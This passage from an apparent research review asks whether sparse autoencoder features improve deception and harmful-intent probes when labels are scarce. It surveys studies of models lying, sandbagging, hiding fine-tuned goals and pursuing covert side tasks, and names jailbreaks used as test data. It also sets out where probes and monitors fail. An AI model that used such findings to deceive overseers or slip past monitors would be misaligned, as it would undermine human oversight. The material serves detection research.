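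On Llama-3.3-70B, the AUC was 0.862 for instructed pairs, 0.941 for role-play and 0.196 for self-description. But the system prompt alone revealed the label, because only the personas answered falsely. When von Klinski and colleagues placed the true and false answers under the same persona prompt, the AUC fell to 0.438 for instructed pairs and 0.819 for role-play, and rose to 0.655 for self-description.

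Self-description is the closest this work comes to testing probes with extremely few labelled examples. Another probe built from a single pair, the answers "yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?", scored 0.549 with separate system prompts and 0.325 with a shared one. An SAE probe trained on such a pair would probably fail too, because the feature that differs most between "Yes" and "No" is more likely to represent agreement than deception.

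Having many labels didn't prevent the problem, and the choice of examples mattered more. One of the eight probes was trained on 129,776 DolusChat responses and scored above 0.9 on the personas under both conditions. On a test where the false answer obeyed a formatting instruction and the true answer broke it, its AUC was 0.032, apparently because it had learned to treat compliance as a sign of honesty. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple facts about cities, translations and chemical elements, including cases where the instructions required a false answer. It scored at least 0.976 on the personas and 1.000 on the formatting test, but they had designed the training data with such tests in mind.

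Probes trained on instructed lies also transfer poorly to MASK. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) reports that a probe trained with the default instructions of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had an AUC of only 0.374 on MASK's questions about known facts. This is a reason to seek even a handful of verified examples of the target behaviour, as in the experiments of Tyagi and Heimersheim.

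A probe can score well on average and still fail in the same way. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that probes on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters reached AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98 on DolusChat. Most of the deceptive test responses followed a prompt to deceive. Only 271 of 2,979 were spontaneous for the smaller model, and 122 of 2,928 for the larger one. At the threshold in use, the probes caught 9% and 2% of these spontaneous lies, or about 24 and 2 responses. The paper doesn't treat this as strong evidence that the probes are broken, because the missed lies are subtle. One of them disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the honest answer. The spontaneous lies would be a good test for SAE probes, but someone would first have to check their labels.

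Zhang and colleagues replayed records of other models' actions through GLM-4.7-Flash and used its activations for their probes. For real cases from Gemini, the probes could therefore detect only what was apparent from the record, not an intention that existed only in Gemini's own activations. A detector for falsification, concealment and evasive wording together had an AUC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% of cases at a false-positive rate of 2%.

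### Cheaper labels instead of sparser features

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, deal with the shortage of labels by changing what the label marks. They leave intent aside and look for knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a tool call.
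- The model states it in a neutral setting and contradicts it only under pressure, as in MASK.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning it.

They based the training labels on evidence in the conversation, because such labels don't depend on which model is speaking. For example, they can take an existing answer known to be honest and add the question "Did you answer accurately?" The reply "No" is then a falsehood, and "Yes" is not. Three quarters of their 163,016 labelled transcripts come from adding follow-up questions to existing datasets, including MASK. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. This estimate comes from comparing the labels with another language model's judgments, so it isn't directly comparable with MASK's 86.4% agreement with manual labels.

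The study trained and tested four types of dense probe, from averaged logistic regressions to a small transformer that combines activations across tokens and layers. The tests used AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. On SHADE-Arena, one set of such tasks, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model monitor that saw only the agent's actions.

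Performance on SHADE-Arena still improved when the training set grew from 3,000 transcripts to about 153,000. This doesn't contradict the finding that a few positives can train a useful probe, because Tyagi and Heimersheim trained and tested on answers from the same benchmark, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues tested on tasks very unlike the training data. Even the smallest training set used by Hollinsworth and colleagues had about 107 transcripts from each of 28 sources, so their results don't show how a dense probe performs with ten labels, or whether an SAE probe would do better.

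Hollinsworth and colleagues' results show that labels that are easy to get can partly replace those that are harder to get. Their probes also detected falsehoods that nobody could identify from the conversation alone. On false answers to politically sensitive questions, all four probes had AUCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. They also tested eight models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, and for five of them the AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997. The more often a team can use the easier labels, the less it has to gain from SAE features, even if these features reduce the number of labels needed. However, the easier labels don't cover intent or statements that mislead without being false.

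On the hidden goals, a baseline that needs no training labels did about as well as the transformer probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUC over the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. To be useful, an SAE probe trained on a handful of lies would have to outperform both this baseline and a dense probe. The baseline might fail against a model that has learned to deceive more thoroughly.

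Better detection doesn't remove the labelling problem, as one of the eight models shows. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained this model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, when talking to free users, the model doesn't believe it has the goal of steering customers. If so, those denials are honest and the probe was right not to flag them. Otherwise, the probe missed nearly every lie to free users.

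## Do SAE features help when later cases differ from the labelled ones?

A team with only a few confirmed cases of deception will probably have found them in one place, such as one model doing one kind of task. A probe trained on those cases may learn something incidental to that source, such as its topic, as in the example of the role-play about selling cars. More examples from the same source won't correct this error, and the probe will fail under distribution shift, when later examples differ in kind from the training examples. To be of much use, SAE features would have to help prevent both this error and fitting to chance patterns.

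In most direct comparisons, SAE probes performed no better than dense probes when later cases differed from the labelled ones, and they often performed worse. The main exception is a commercial study on detecting personal data.

### Deception probes on unfamiliar deception

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained dense probes on role-play scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three other kinds of deception. The AUC was 0.874 when the model denied insider trading under questioning, 0.706 when it concealed the trading in a report, and 0.606 for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The activations did contain the information needed to detect these kinds of deception, since probes trained on labelled examples of each kind reached AUCs between 0.869 and 0.950, even when restricted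 to the 100 directions along which the role-play examples varied most.

A probe restricted to a few of these 100 directions transferred much better. Yoo and Skapars set its weights with role-play labels but chose the directions using labels from the new setting. The AUC rose to 0.929 for concealed trading with about 15 directions, and to 0.832 for sandbagging with about 14. So sparse solutions that transfer well can exist.

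The role-play labels alone weren't enough to identify which directions to use. When Yoo and Skapars kept the directions that mattered most to the role-play probe, the resulting probe transferred about as poorly as the original. An SAE probe could have the same problem, because it uses the features that best separate the labelled examples. SAE features also didn't improve transfer between the kinds of lie that Moustafa and colleagues studied.

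### Google DeepMind's test with new jailbreaks

*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, March 2025) directly tested whether SAE features keep a probe from relying on accidental patterns in its training data. The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B to detect harmful intent in prompts. A prompt counted as harmful whether or not the model complied.

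They added jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model comply, to some of the harmful prompts. They also turned some harmful-looking prompts into harmless ones, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The shifted test used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless rewrites:

| | Training | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |
| Main sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, internal chat data |
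| Jailbreaks | Two invented characters, one known as "AIM", and a suffix found by automated search | An "evil confidant" character and a prompt by the jailbreaker Pliny |
| Harmless rewrites | Count the words; ignore this item in a list | Repeat in capitals; find synonyms |

The training set also included a fourth jailbreak, in which the model acts out the request as a character in a coming-of-age show. When jailbreaks differed in strength, the team put the weaker ones in the training set to make the shifted test harder.

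The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training set, 1.0 on 1,014 further examples of the same kind, and 0.999 on the shifted test. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. An SAE probe with about 20 features fitted the training set and did almost perfectly on further examples of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the shifted test. Selecting features by the difference between class averages or by L1 regression gave similar results. The DeepMind team had predicted that dense probes would lose more performance under the shift than SAE probes.

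The SAEs may have done worse than the dense probe partly because they were trained on ordinary text, while the task involved chat. Fine-tuning them on the model's conversations closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs on chat data alone worked no better than fine-tuning. Adding the probe's training prompts, without labels, to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference. Training an SAE on unlabelled examples of deception might therefore not help much.

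The SAEs also lost information that mattered under the shift. The team trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations and compared them with probes trained on the original activations. With the SAE before fine-tuning, reconstruction lowered the AUC by 0.0018 on further examples of the same kind and by 0.048 on the shifted test, so a developer who checked only familiar examples would have seen almost no loss. Fine-tuning the SAE reduced the loss on the shifted test to 0.039.

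The study is limited as evidence about scarce labels for two reasons. First, 4,046 examples are enough to rule out most chance patterns, so it tests only whether SAE features protect against misleading patterns specific to the source of the training data. Second, the dense probe was so good that an SAE probe could at best have tied with it. SAE features might help more where dense probes transfer badly, as in the sandbagging test. However, the team also cites Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who found that dense probes outperformed SAE probes on deception itself.

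### When dense probes learn the phrasing

Dense probes for harmful prompts don't always transfer so well. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained them on last-token activations from the last layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on other prompts from the training datasets, but between 0% and 43% on malicious prompts from two datasets not used in training, HarmBench and AdvBench.

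To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts but kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When Wang and colleagues also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified at least 83% of the prompts as harmless in the cases they tested. A simple classifier based on word counts did almost as well as the probes on familiar data, which also suggests that the task could be solved without recognising harm.

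These accuracies depend on a threshold, so they aren't directly comparable with the AUC of 0.999 in the DeepMind study. The training data probably also contributed to the difference. The DeepMind training set included harmless prompts that looked harmful, so a probe that relied on alarming wording would have made mistakes in training. Such negatives, including the honest MASK answers from the same scenarios as the lies, may provide some of the protection against relying on such cues that researchers hoped to get from SAE features.

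### Why a sparse probe can pick the wrong feature

The DeepMind team had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that each had its own feature or small group of features. After seeing the results, the team gave four reasons why a sparse probe might fail:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect SAE wouldn't help.
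- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely.
- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the SAE.
- Accidents of the training data may have features that are just as good as those for the concept.

They suspect a mixture of these, and say they are now much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe under a shift. Better SAEs could fix the second and third problems. The fourth could remain, because a better SAE may also have a cleaner feature for something like question marks.

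A small example shows how much the fourth reason matters. Suppose one feature represents the concept, ten others represent accidents of the source, and their directions are all at right angles to one another. In the labelled examples, the concept's feature is 3 units stronger on positives than on negatives, each accidental feature is 2 units stronger, and nothing else varies. L1 regression puts all its weight on the feature with the largest difference, while L2 regression weights every feature in proportion to its difference. In later cases, each accidental feature is present in half the texts, independently of the label and the other features. The only change in the second row of the table is that one accidental feature differs by 4 units instead of 2.

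| Strongest feature in the labelled examples | AUC on later cases, L1 | AUC on later cases, L2 |
|---|---|---|
| The concept (3 units) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| An accident (4 units) | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The sparse probe does better than the dense probe if the concept happens to have the strongest feature, and much worse if it doesn't. The dense probe always uses both the concept and accidental correlations. A real SAE probe uses more than one feature and falls somewhere in between. With only a few labelled examples from one source, the labels can't show which row applies.

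A commenter on the DeepMind study suggested that an SAE might find the model's own version of a concept, which could differ slightly from the labellers' version. The commenter proposed testing whether SAE features can predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse a request. For deception, the test would be to predict whether the model is about to lie, which is closer to what a monitor needs than classifying texts by other people's definitions.

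### Eight shifted tasks and the "living room" feature

Kantamneni and colleagues tested distribution shift on eight of their tasks. They trained each probe under standard conditions, with up to 1,024 examples, and tested it on 300 examples of a different kind:

- For three tasks about phrases ("living room", "social security" and "control group"), they changed the language of the text.
- For three tasks about historical figures, they altered the form of the names or used cartoon characters instead.
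- For one task on grammar and one on logical entailment, they used existing test sets designed to be unusually difficult.

The dense probe generally did better than the SAE probe. The choice of SAE may have contributed. The team used one with an L0 of 114 so that it could look up descriptions of the features on Neuronpedia, but SAEs with a higher L0 had given better probes in its other experiments.

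In the "living room" task, a feature with an AUC of 0.99 on English text scored only 0.64 after the text was translated into French. When the team translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. It represents the phrase in English, which more English examples could not have revealed. Choosing another feature from the shortlist wouldn't have helped much, because none of the eight features that differed most between the classes scored above 0.65 on the French test. Removing features that looked irrelevant improved transfer on some tasks, but by much less than the shift had reduced performance.

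Evidence on whether SAE features work across languages is mixed. Tillman and Mossing also found that SAE probes had trouble with new languages, but Bricken and colleagues found that they had an advantage. A deception feature could be similarly narrow, for example by responding to lies told in customer service but not to false reports about code.

Newer training methods have reduced the problem but not solved it. In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs learn overly specific features because some words often occur together in their training text. To break up these combinations, they replaced 30% of the tokens with "..." while collecting activations for SAE training. On the same eight shifted tasks, this improved the average AUC of SAE probes by 1.48% on Pythia-160M and 2.4% on Gemma-2-2B, but dense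 probes still did better on both models. The SAEs were small, with 4,096 features and an L0 of 20, so larger ones might behave differently.

The synthetic experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that more unlabelled data won't be enough. The researchers withheld some combinations of concepts during training and tested on those. For instance, the target concept might appear only with a second concept in training, then with a third in testing. Training SAEs on more examples didn't close the gap between them and classical sparse coding. Linear probes on the raw inputs also did worse on the new combinations. Nobody has repeated this test on natural text, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts.

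### Useful features that the labels don't find

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, which studied a different concept, whether a question can be answered from what the model has read or knows. They trained probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of text passages with questions, and tested them on four other datasets. Each SAE probe used one of the 131,000 features in an SAE for a Gemma 2 chat model.

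The best features reached about 0.8 accuracy on SQuAD, compared with about 0.9 for the dense probe. On new datasets, neither method was consistently better. Both did well on equations with missing variables. A few of the top features matched the dense probe on another set of reading questions, and a few did well on questions about celebrities, where the dense probe did badly. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions. The dense probe's results varied a lot depending on which SQuAD examples it was trained on, so a single training run would not reliably show how well either method transfers.

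Heindrich and colleagues could find a feature with an accuracy above 80% for every dataset if they searched with labels from that dataset. At layer 20, the good features for yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities were different from the ones they had found with SQuAD. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't transfer better than the best single feature. As in the experiments of Yoo and Skapars, a solution that transferred better existed, but finding it required labels from the new setting, which a team with five lies from one source doesn't have.

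### From synthetic to real personal data

The strongest result in favour of SAE features comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. It worked with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, to detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. To protect users' privacy, they trained the detectors only on synthetic messages written by a language model and tested them on real ones. The real messages varied more in length and format and contained a different mix of personal data.

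The probes classified each token separately, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B or the 32,768 features of an SAE that Goodfire had trained on English and Japanese text. Goodfire compared several detectors:

- a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on SAE features
- XGBoost and a random forest on raw activations
- attention probes on raw activations and on SAE features
- DeBERTa, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task

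On real messages in both languages, the random forest on SAE features had higher recall than any other probe. Its recall also dropped much less between synthetic and real data than the recall of probes on raw activations. It matched DeBERTa when a detector had to mark the exact boundaries of each item, but did worse than DeBERTa when marking half the item was enough. Goodfire gives the recall figures only in plots. Rakuten deployed the SAE probe.

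The study's most prominent results compare the SAE probe with prompting, rather than with a dense probe on the activations. The SAE probe had an F1 score of 96%, against 51% for asking the same Llama model to find the personal data. It also cost between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much as prompting larger models that performed about as well. A dense probe would save about as much, because it uses the same small model.

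The advantage surprised Goodfire, which suggests several explanations. The shift may have been larger than in earlier studies, and the task was to classify tokens instead of whole prompts. The SAE had only 8 features for every number in the activation, which may have kept it from splitting concepts across many narrow features. Much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama-3.1-8B doesn't officially support. In a separate test on synthetic data, SAE probes did better than dense probes on Japanese and mixed text but not on English alone.

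The choice of classifier may be another reason. Each split in a decision tree uses one input, which suits SAE features better than the individual numbers in an activation, as maximum pooling does. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and reports the classifier that worked best for each kind of input, but the classifier that works best on synthetic messages may not transfer best to real ones. The attention probes, which can learn any direction in the activation, transferred better than the tree-based probes on raw activations, but not as well as the random forest on SAE features.

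Phone numbers and addresses are also easier to detect than deception. They are common in ordinary text and recognisable from a few tokens, so an SAE is likely to have features for them. Labels weren't scarce either, because a language model can write as many labelled examples as the developers want. But teams that train deception probes on lies told on request face a similar shift when they use the probes on spontaneous lies. Goodfire's result is a good reason to test SAE probes on that shift, alongside dense probes with a linear classifier.

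## Can the descriptions of features stand in for labels?

Most published SAE features come with a short written description, such as "mentions of living rooms". A person or a language model could read these descriptions and choose the features related to deception, with few or no labelled examples. Descriptions might also reveal that a feature is irrelevant when more examples from the same source can't. For instance, a feature for car sales might separate five deceptive answers from five honest ones, but its description shows that it isn't about deception.

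The hope that descriptions could stand in for labels predates SAE probes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) mentions an "ambitious dream" of listing all of a model's features in terms people understand, and so guaranteeing that the model won't deceive anyone. So far, descriptions have been more useful for finding faults in datasets than for building better probes.

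### How researchers generate descriptions

An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to describe by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, set out a typical automated method:

1. Run the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of general text and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, show a second language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed.
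3. Ask it for a short description of the pattern.
4. Give the description to a language model along with new snippets, and ask which of them activate the feature.

Generating the descriptions costs about $200 per million features. The fourth step tests the descriptions. In a variant called fuzzing, the scoring model receives snippets with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marks are in the right places. In simulation, an older test that costs at least five times as much, the model predicts the feature's strength on every token. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of the descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

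If the second model is given only the snippets with the strongest activations, it tends to write a description too specific to cover the weaker ones. If it is given snippets from the whole range, the description can become too vague. Features that respond to long stretches of text are hard to describe from 32 tokens, and features for deception may well be among these. Rare features may not activate in the sampled text at all. In SAEs with 131,000 features for Gemma-2-9B, 15% of the features were never active in the 10 million tokens, although longer passages reduced this to 5%.

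Some features are also easier to describe by their effect on what the model writes next than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. Average scores can hide such cases. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that an SAE can score well on average even if its most frequently active features are hard to interpret.

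### Choosing features by meaning

Choosing features whose descriptions match the concept doesn't require class averages, so the number of labelled examples matters less. A single well-chosen feature can rank new examples without any labels, although setting a threshold for a monitor still requires some labels.

Using descriptions to narrow down the features could reduce the number that match the labels by chance. Suppose someone reads the descriptions of 16,384 features and keeps 20, including the right one. If each irrelevant feature is active on 2.5% of examples, one example per class leaves an average of about 0.5 chance matches instead of 398. If pooling raises the activation rate to 30%, three examples per class leave 0.2 instead of 152. The real reduction would be smaller, because features with similar descriptions tend to be active on the same texts.

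The saving also depends on the right feature being on the shortlist, and a wrong description can keep it off. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identifies places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone choosing features by description would probably have left it out. Other descriptions were accurate and showed that the feature relied on a shortcut. The best single feature for fake news, with an AUC of 0.968, responds to conspiracy theories and secretive organisations, so it will probably miss a fake story about a football transfer.

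Prompted probing, which asks the model a written question about the concept, also uses the concept's meaning, but it doesn't require a description of the right feature.

### A language model ranks eight features

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether feature descriptions could make SAE probes more robust to distribution shift. For three of their shifted tasks, they took the eight features that differed most between the classes and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe them. They then had OpenAI's o1 rank the features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. They told o1 what the shift was and instructed it to rank a feature lower if the shift would make it misleading. Finally, they trained probes on the top-ranked feature alone, the top two, and so on up to all eight.

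Keeping only the top feature raised the AUC after the shift by 0.024 for the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for logical entailment, but it failed on the third task, telling whether a historical figure was a politician. The paper's main text says that the AUC "increases" by 0.077 on that task, but it also concludes that the task needs all eight features, and the appendix lists the task as a failure. The AUC therefore almost certainly fell by 0.077, which would make the average change across the three tasks about zero.

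The paper gives details for the "living room" task, where the shift was a translation into French. The descriptions here are shortened:

| Rank by o1 | Description | AUC, English | AUC, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Indoor locations, times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4 | Parts of a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 5 | Places and attractions for travellers | 0.67 | 0.45 |
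| 6 | Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 7 | Technical terms in computing and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 8 | Laboratory materials and equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The feature for technical terms, in the seventh row, was the second best of the eight according to the labels, but o1 recognised it as irrelevant, and it was useless in French. By contrast, the feature in the eighth row, which o1 ranked last, did best after the shift. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that either its description is poor or the French test set has some accidental property that the feature picks up.

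The paper says that o1's ranking roughly matches performance after the shift. This is true of the first seven features, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but including the eighth lowers the correlation to 0.17. Ranking the features by their AUC in English instead gives 0.21. With only eight features, these figures are very uncertain, but they give no reason to prefer descriptions to labels.

The test was also limited as evidence about scarce labels, because up to 1,024 labelled examples had already narrowed 131,000 features to eight before o1 received any descriptions. A team with five examples would have a worse shortlist, so descriptions could help more, but the choice of features would also depend more on them.

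### Finding faults in the labels

One of the 113 tasks is to tell human writing from ChatGPT text. A single feature did this with an AUC of 0.82, but its description was misleading. The description mentioned statistical data and measurements, but when Kantamneni and colleagues looked at where the feature was active, they found mostly full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space, so a probe on the last token could do well without learning anything about style.

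The dense probe could have led to the same discovery, because its highest scores across 2.8 million tokens of general text were also mostly on punctuation.

The second case concerns CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature in the SAE with a million features seemed to be active on ungrammatical sentences, but its AUC was only 0.76. Many of its apparent mistakes were errors in the labels. For example, CoLA lists "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them.

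Kantamneni and colleagues then trained a dense probe, an SAE probe with 128 features and a classifier on this single feature, all on the original labels. The three were about equally accurate overall when measured against the majority verdict. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single feature did best and the dense probe did considerably worse than both SAE methods.

The single feature's lead on the mislabelled quarter of the sentences is less impressive than it sounds. If two classifiers are equally accurate overall, the one that does better on that quarter must do worse on the rest. A lead of 12 percentage points on the mislabelled sentences, for instance, implies a deficit of 4 points on the others. A classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would get every mislabelled sentence wrong, while random guessing would get about half of them right. The single feature's lead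 may be partly because it had less freedom to fit the labels, including the wrong ones.

The dense probe also exposed the fault. Among the sentences labelled grammatical, the ones it rated most likely to be ungrammatical included "In front of them happen" and the same sentence about tobacco.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly used SAE features to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts in their data on harmful intent, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. They removed these differences before comparing probes. They think they could plausibly have found them without an SAE, given more time. They also point out that removing them may have helped the dense probe, which could otherwise have learned the formatting. SAE features may therefore have contributed to the dense probe's near-perfect result on new jailbreaks.

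SAE features are easier to check this way than a dense probe, which combines everything it has learned into one direction. An SAE gives several candidate features separately, often with descriptions that are already online. For a small set of deception labels, reading that list is a quick way to notice if all the lies share a topic or a format, but it won't show whether the model believed what it said.

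### "Deception" features during lies in a game

The simplest way to detect deception without labels would be to search the feature descriptions for "deception" and monitor the matching features. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tried this on lies told in a game.

In the game, which is based on Secret Hitler, the model secretly leads the Fascists and wins if the other players elect it president. The prompt includes five completed rounds. In the sixth, the other players ask the model directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. A rule forbids lying, but nobody enforces it. All 38 models in the study lied at least once, although Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials.

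DeLeeuw and colleagues searched the descriptions of about 16,000 features in a Gemma Scope SAE for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation". Features described as "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. They were also inactive on selected examples from an earlier study in which a model hides insider trading from its manager. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

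Even that feature may not detect lies. The game is about secret roles, so the feature could be just as active when a model admits to being the Fascist. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how active it is on honest answers, and they list further control conditions as future work.

The features may be inactive because their descriptions come from text about deception, such as stories of betrayal or reports of political lies. When a model falsely writes "I am a Liberal", the sentence looks the same as an honest one and contains nothing to activate a feature that responds to the subject of deception.

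DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's strength while the model writes. They adjusted more than 100 features in Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, in a version of the game with snails and slugs. The model kept lying about its side even with deception features at their minimum, whereas turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning them. Steering did affect lying in a few cases. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but made the text much less coherent. Maximising a feature for people falling for trickery could make the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly.

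These are pilot results. The team had no computing budget, ran few trials for most models, and instructed the models to play "ruthlessly to win". Many of these lies would count as role-play by the stricter standard in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Still, each trial involves a single false answer, which is what a monitor has to catch, and the features with the most promising descriptions mostly failed to detect it.

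The same study reports better results with features chosen by the difference between class averages. The researchers gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared the responses that carried out the trade with those that refused. In plots of the feature strengths, the two groups formed separate clusters. DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that features can work without descriptions where descriptions fail. But the groups may have separated simply because responses that make a trade contain the details of a trade. The descriptions of the top features include "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". The labels recorded whether the model traded, not whether it lied, so the result isn't evidence about deception.

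### Persona features in misaligned models

A more successful approach is to let the data suggest features first and read the descriptions afterwards. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used it at OpenAI to study a strange effect. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow field, such as car maintenance, it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million features trained on ordinary text:

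1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 44 test prompts and compute each feature's average strength in both.
2. Rank the features by how much their strength increased.
3. Steer the original model with each of the top 1,000 and have another language model grade how misaligned its answers become.
4. Describe the features with the strongest effect by reading the texts that activate them most.

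The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so it was named the "toxic persona" feature. In the experiments, the increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Someone searching the feature descriptions for bad car advice would not have chosen it.

The researchers ranked the features without labelling individual answers, but they knew which models had trained on bad data, and the third step relied on a grader. They also tried ranking the features using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the test prompts. The toxic persona feature came 58th out of 2.1 million, and three features for sarcasm were also in the top 100. A person could read 100 descriptions in about an hour, but would still need the grader to find out which of those features matter.

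The feature also gave early warning of misalignment, since its strength rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while misaligned answers first appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

These results are about telling models apart, which is easier than telling answers apart because averaging over many answers reduces noise. Suppose that a feature is 0.3 standard deviations stronger in a misaligned model's answers, and that answers vary independently and normally. The feature then distinguishes the models with an AUC of 0.58 from a single answer, but 0.92 from the average over 44 answers. The toxic persona feature was stronger than this, since its average on one prompt was enough to classify the models accurately. But the labels were still for models rather than individual answers, and a misaligned model also gives many harmless answers.

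In one test on individual texts, Wang and colleagues used a feature's highest strength in a prompt to detect jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. Without any training on labelled jailbreaks, this gave an AUC of 0.96 against ordinary prompts and 0.93 against other kinds of jailbreak. A feature can therefore classify individual texts well when it happens to match the concept.

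For deception, the closest result comes from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of cheating at programming tasks. It scored zero on the main test of misalignment but was more likely, for instance, to answer confidently when a question required tools it didn't have. The same ranking and steering steps identified a feature that is highly active on conversations in which one character lies to another. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made such answers more common. Unlike most of the features that DeLeeuw and colleagues found by keyword, it seems to influence deceptive behaviour. However, the experiment didn't measure whether how strongly it activates separates deceptive answers from honest ones. Measuring this would require answers with trustworthy labels, although far fewer than searching 2.1 million features would.

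## Why does the expected advantage rarely appear?

Current SAEs lose information and often divide one concept among several features, which could cancel the advantage. These faults are well documented, but they don't fully explain the results with few labels. Better training might remove these faults, but even a perfect SAE might not help. The language model might not represent deception as a single concept, a few labels might not be enough to identify the right features, or a dense probe might need so few labels that an SAE could hardly reduce the number.

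### Lost information

An SAE probe can't use information that the SAE has lost. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that the usual measure of this loss can be very misleading. It is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction. The cause is "massive activations", unusually large values that appear in a few of the activation's numbers at a few tokens. An SAE that reproduces this one direction scores well, however poorly it reproduces everything else. If the direction holds a share *w* of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then

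$$\text{unexplained share outside the direction} \;\approx\; \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1-w}$$

Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance on Qwen-2.5-7B but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. They then removed that direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output. This reduced the error on the remaining variance by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% for the other models they tested.

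This fault probably doesn't explain the disappointing results on Gemma-2-9B, the model used in the largest comparison using small samples. Its dominant direction accounts for 70% of the variance, the lowest share of the ten models, so the true loss is about three times the loss implied by the usual score, compared with about 890 times for Qwen-2.5-7B.

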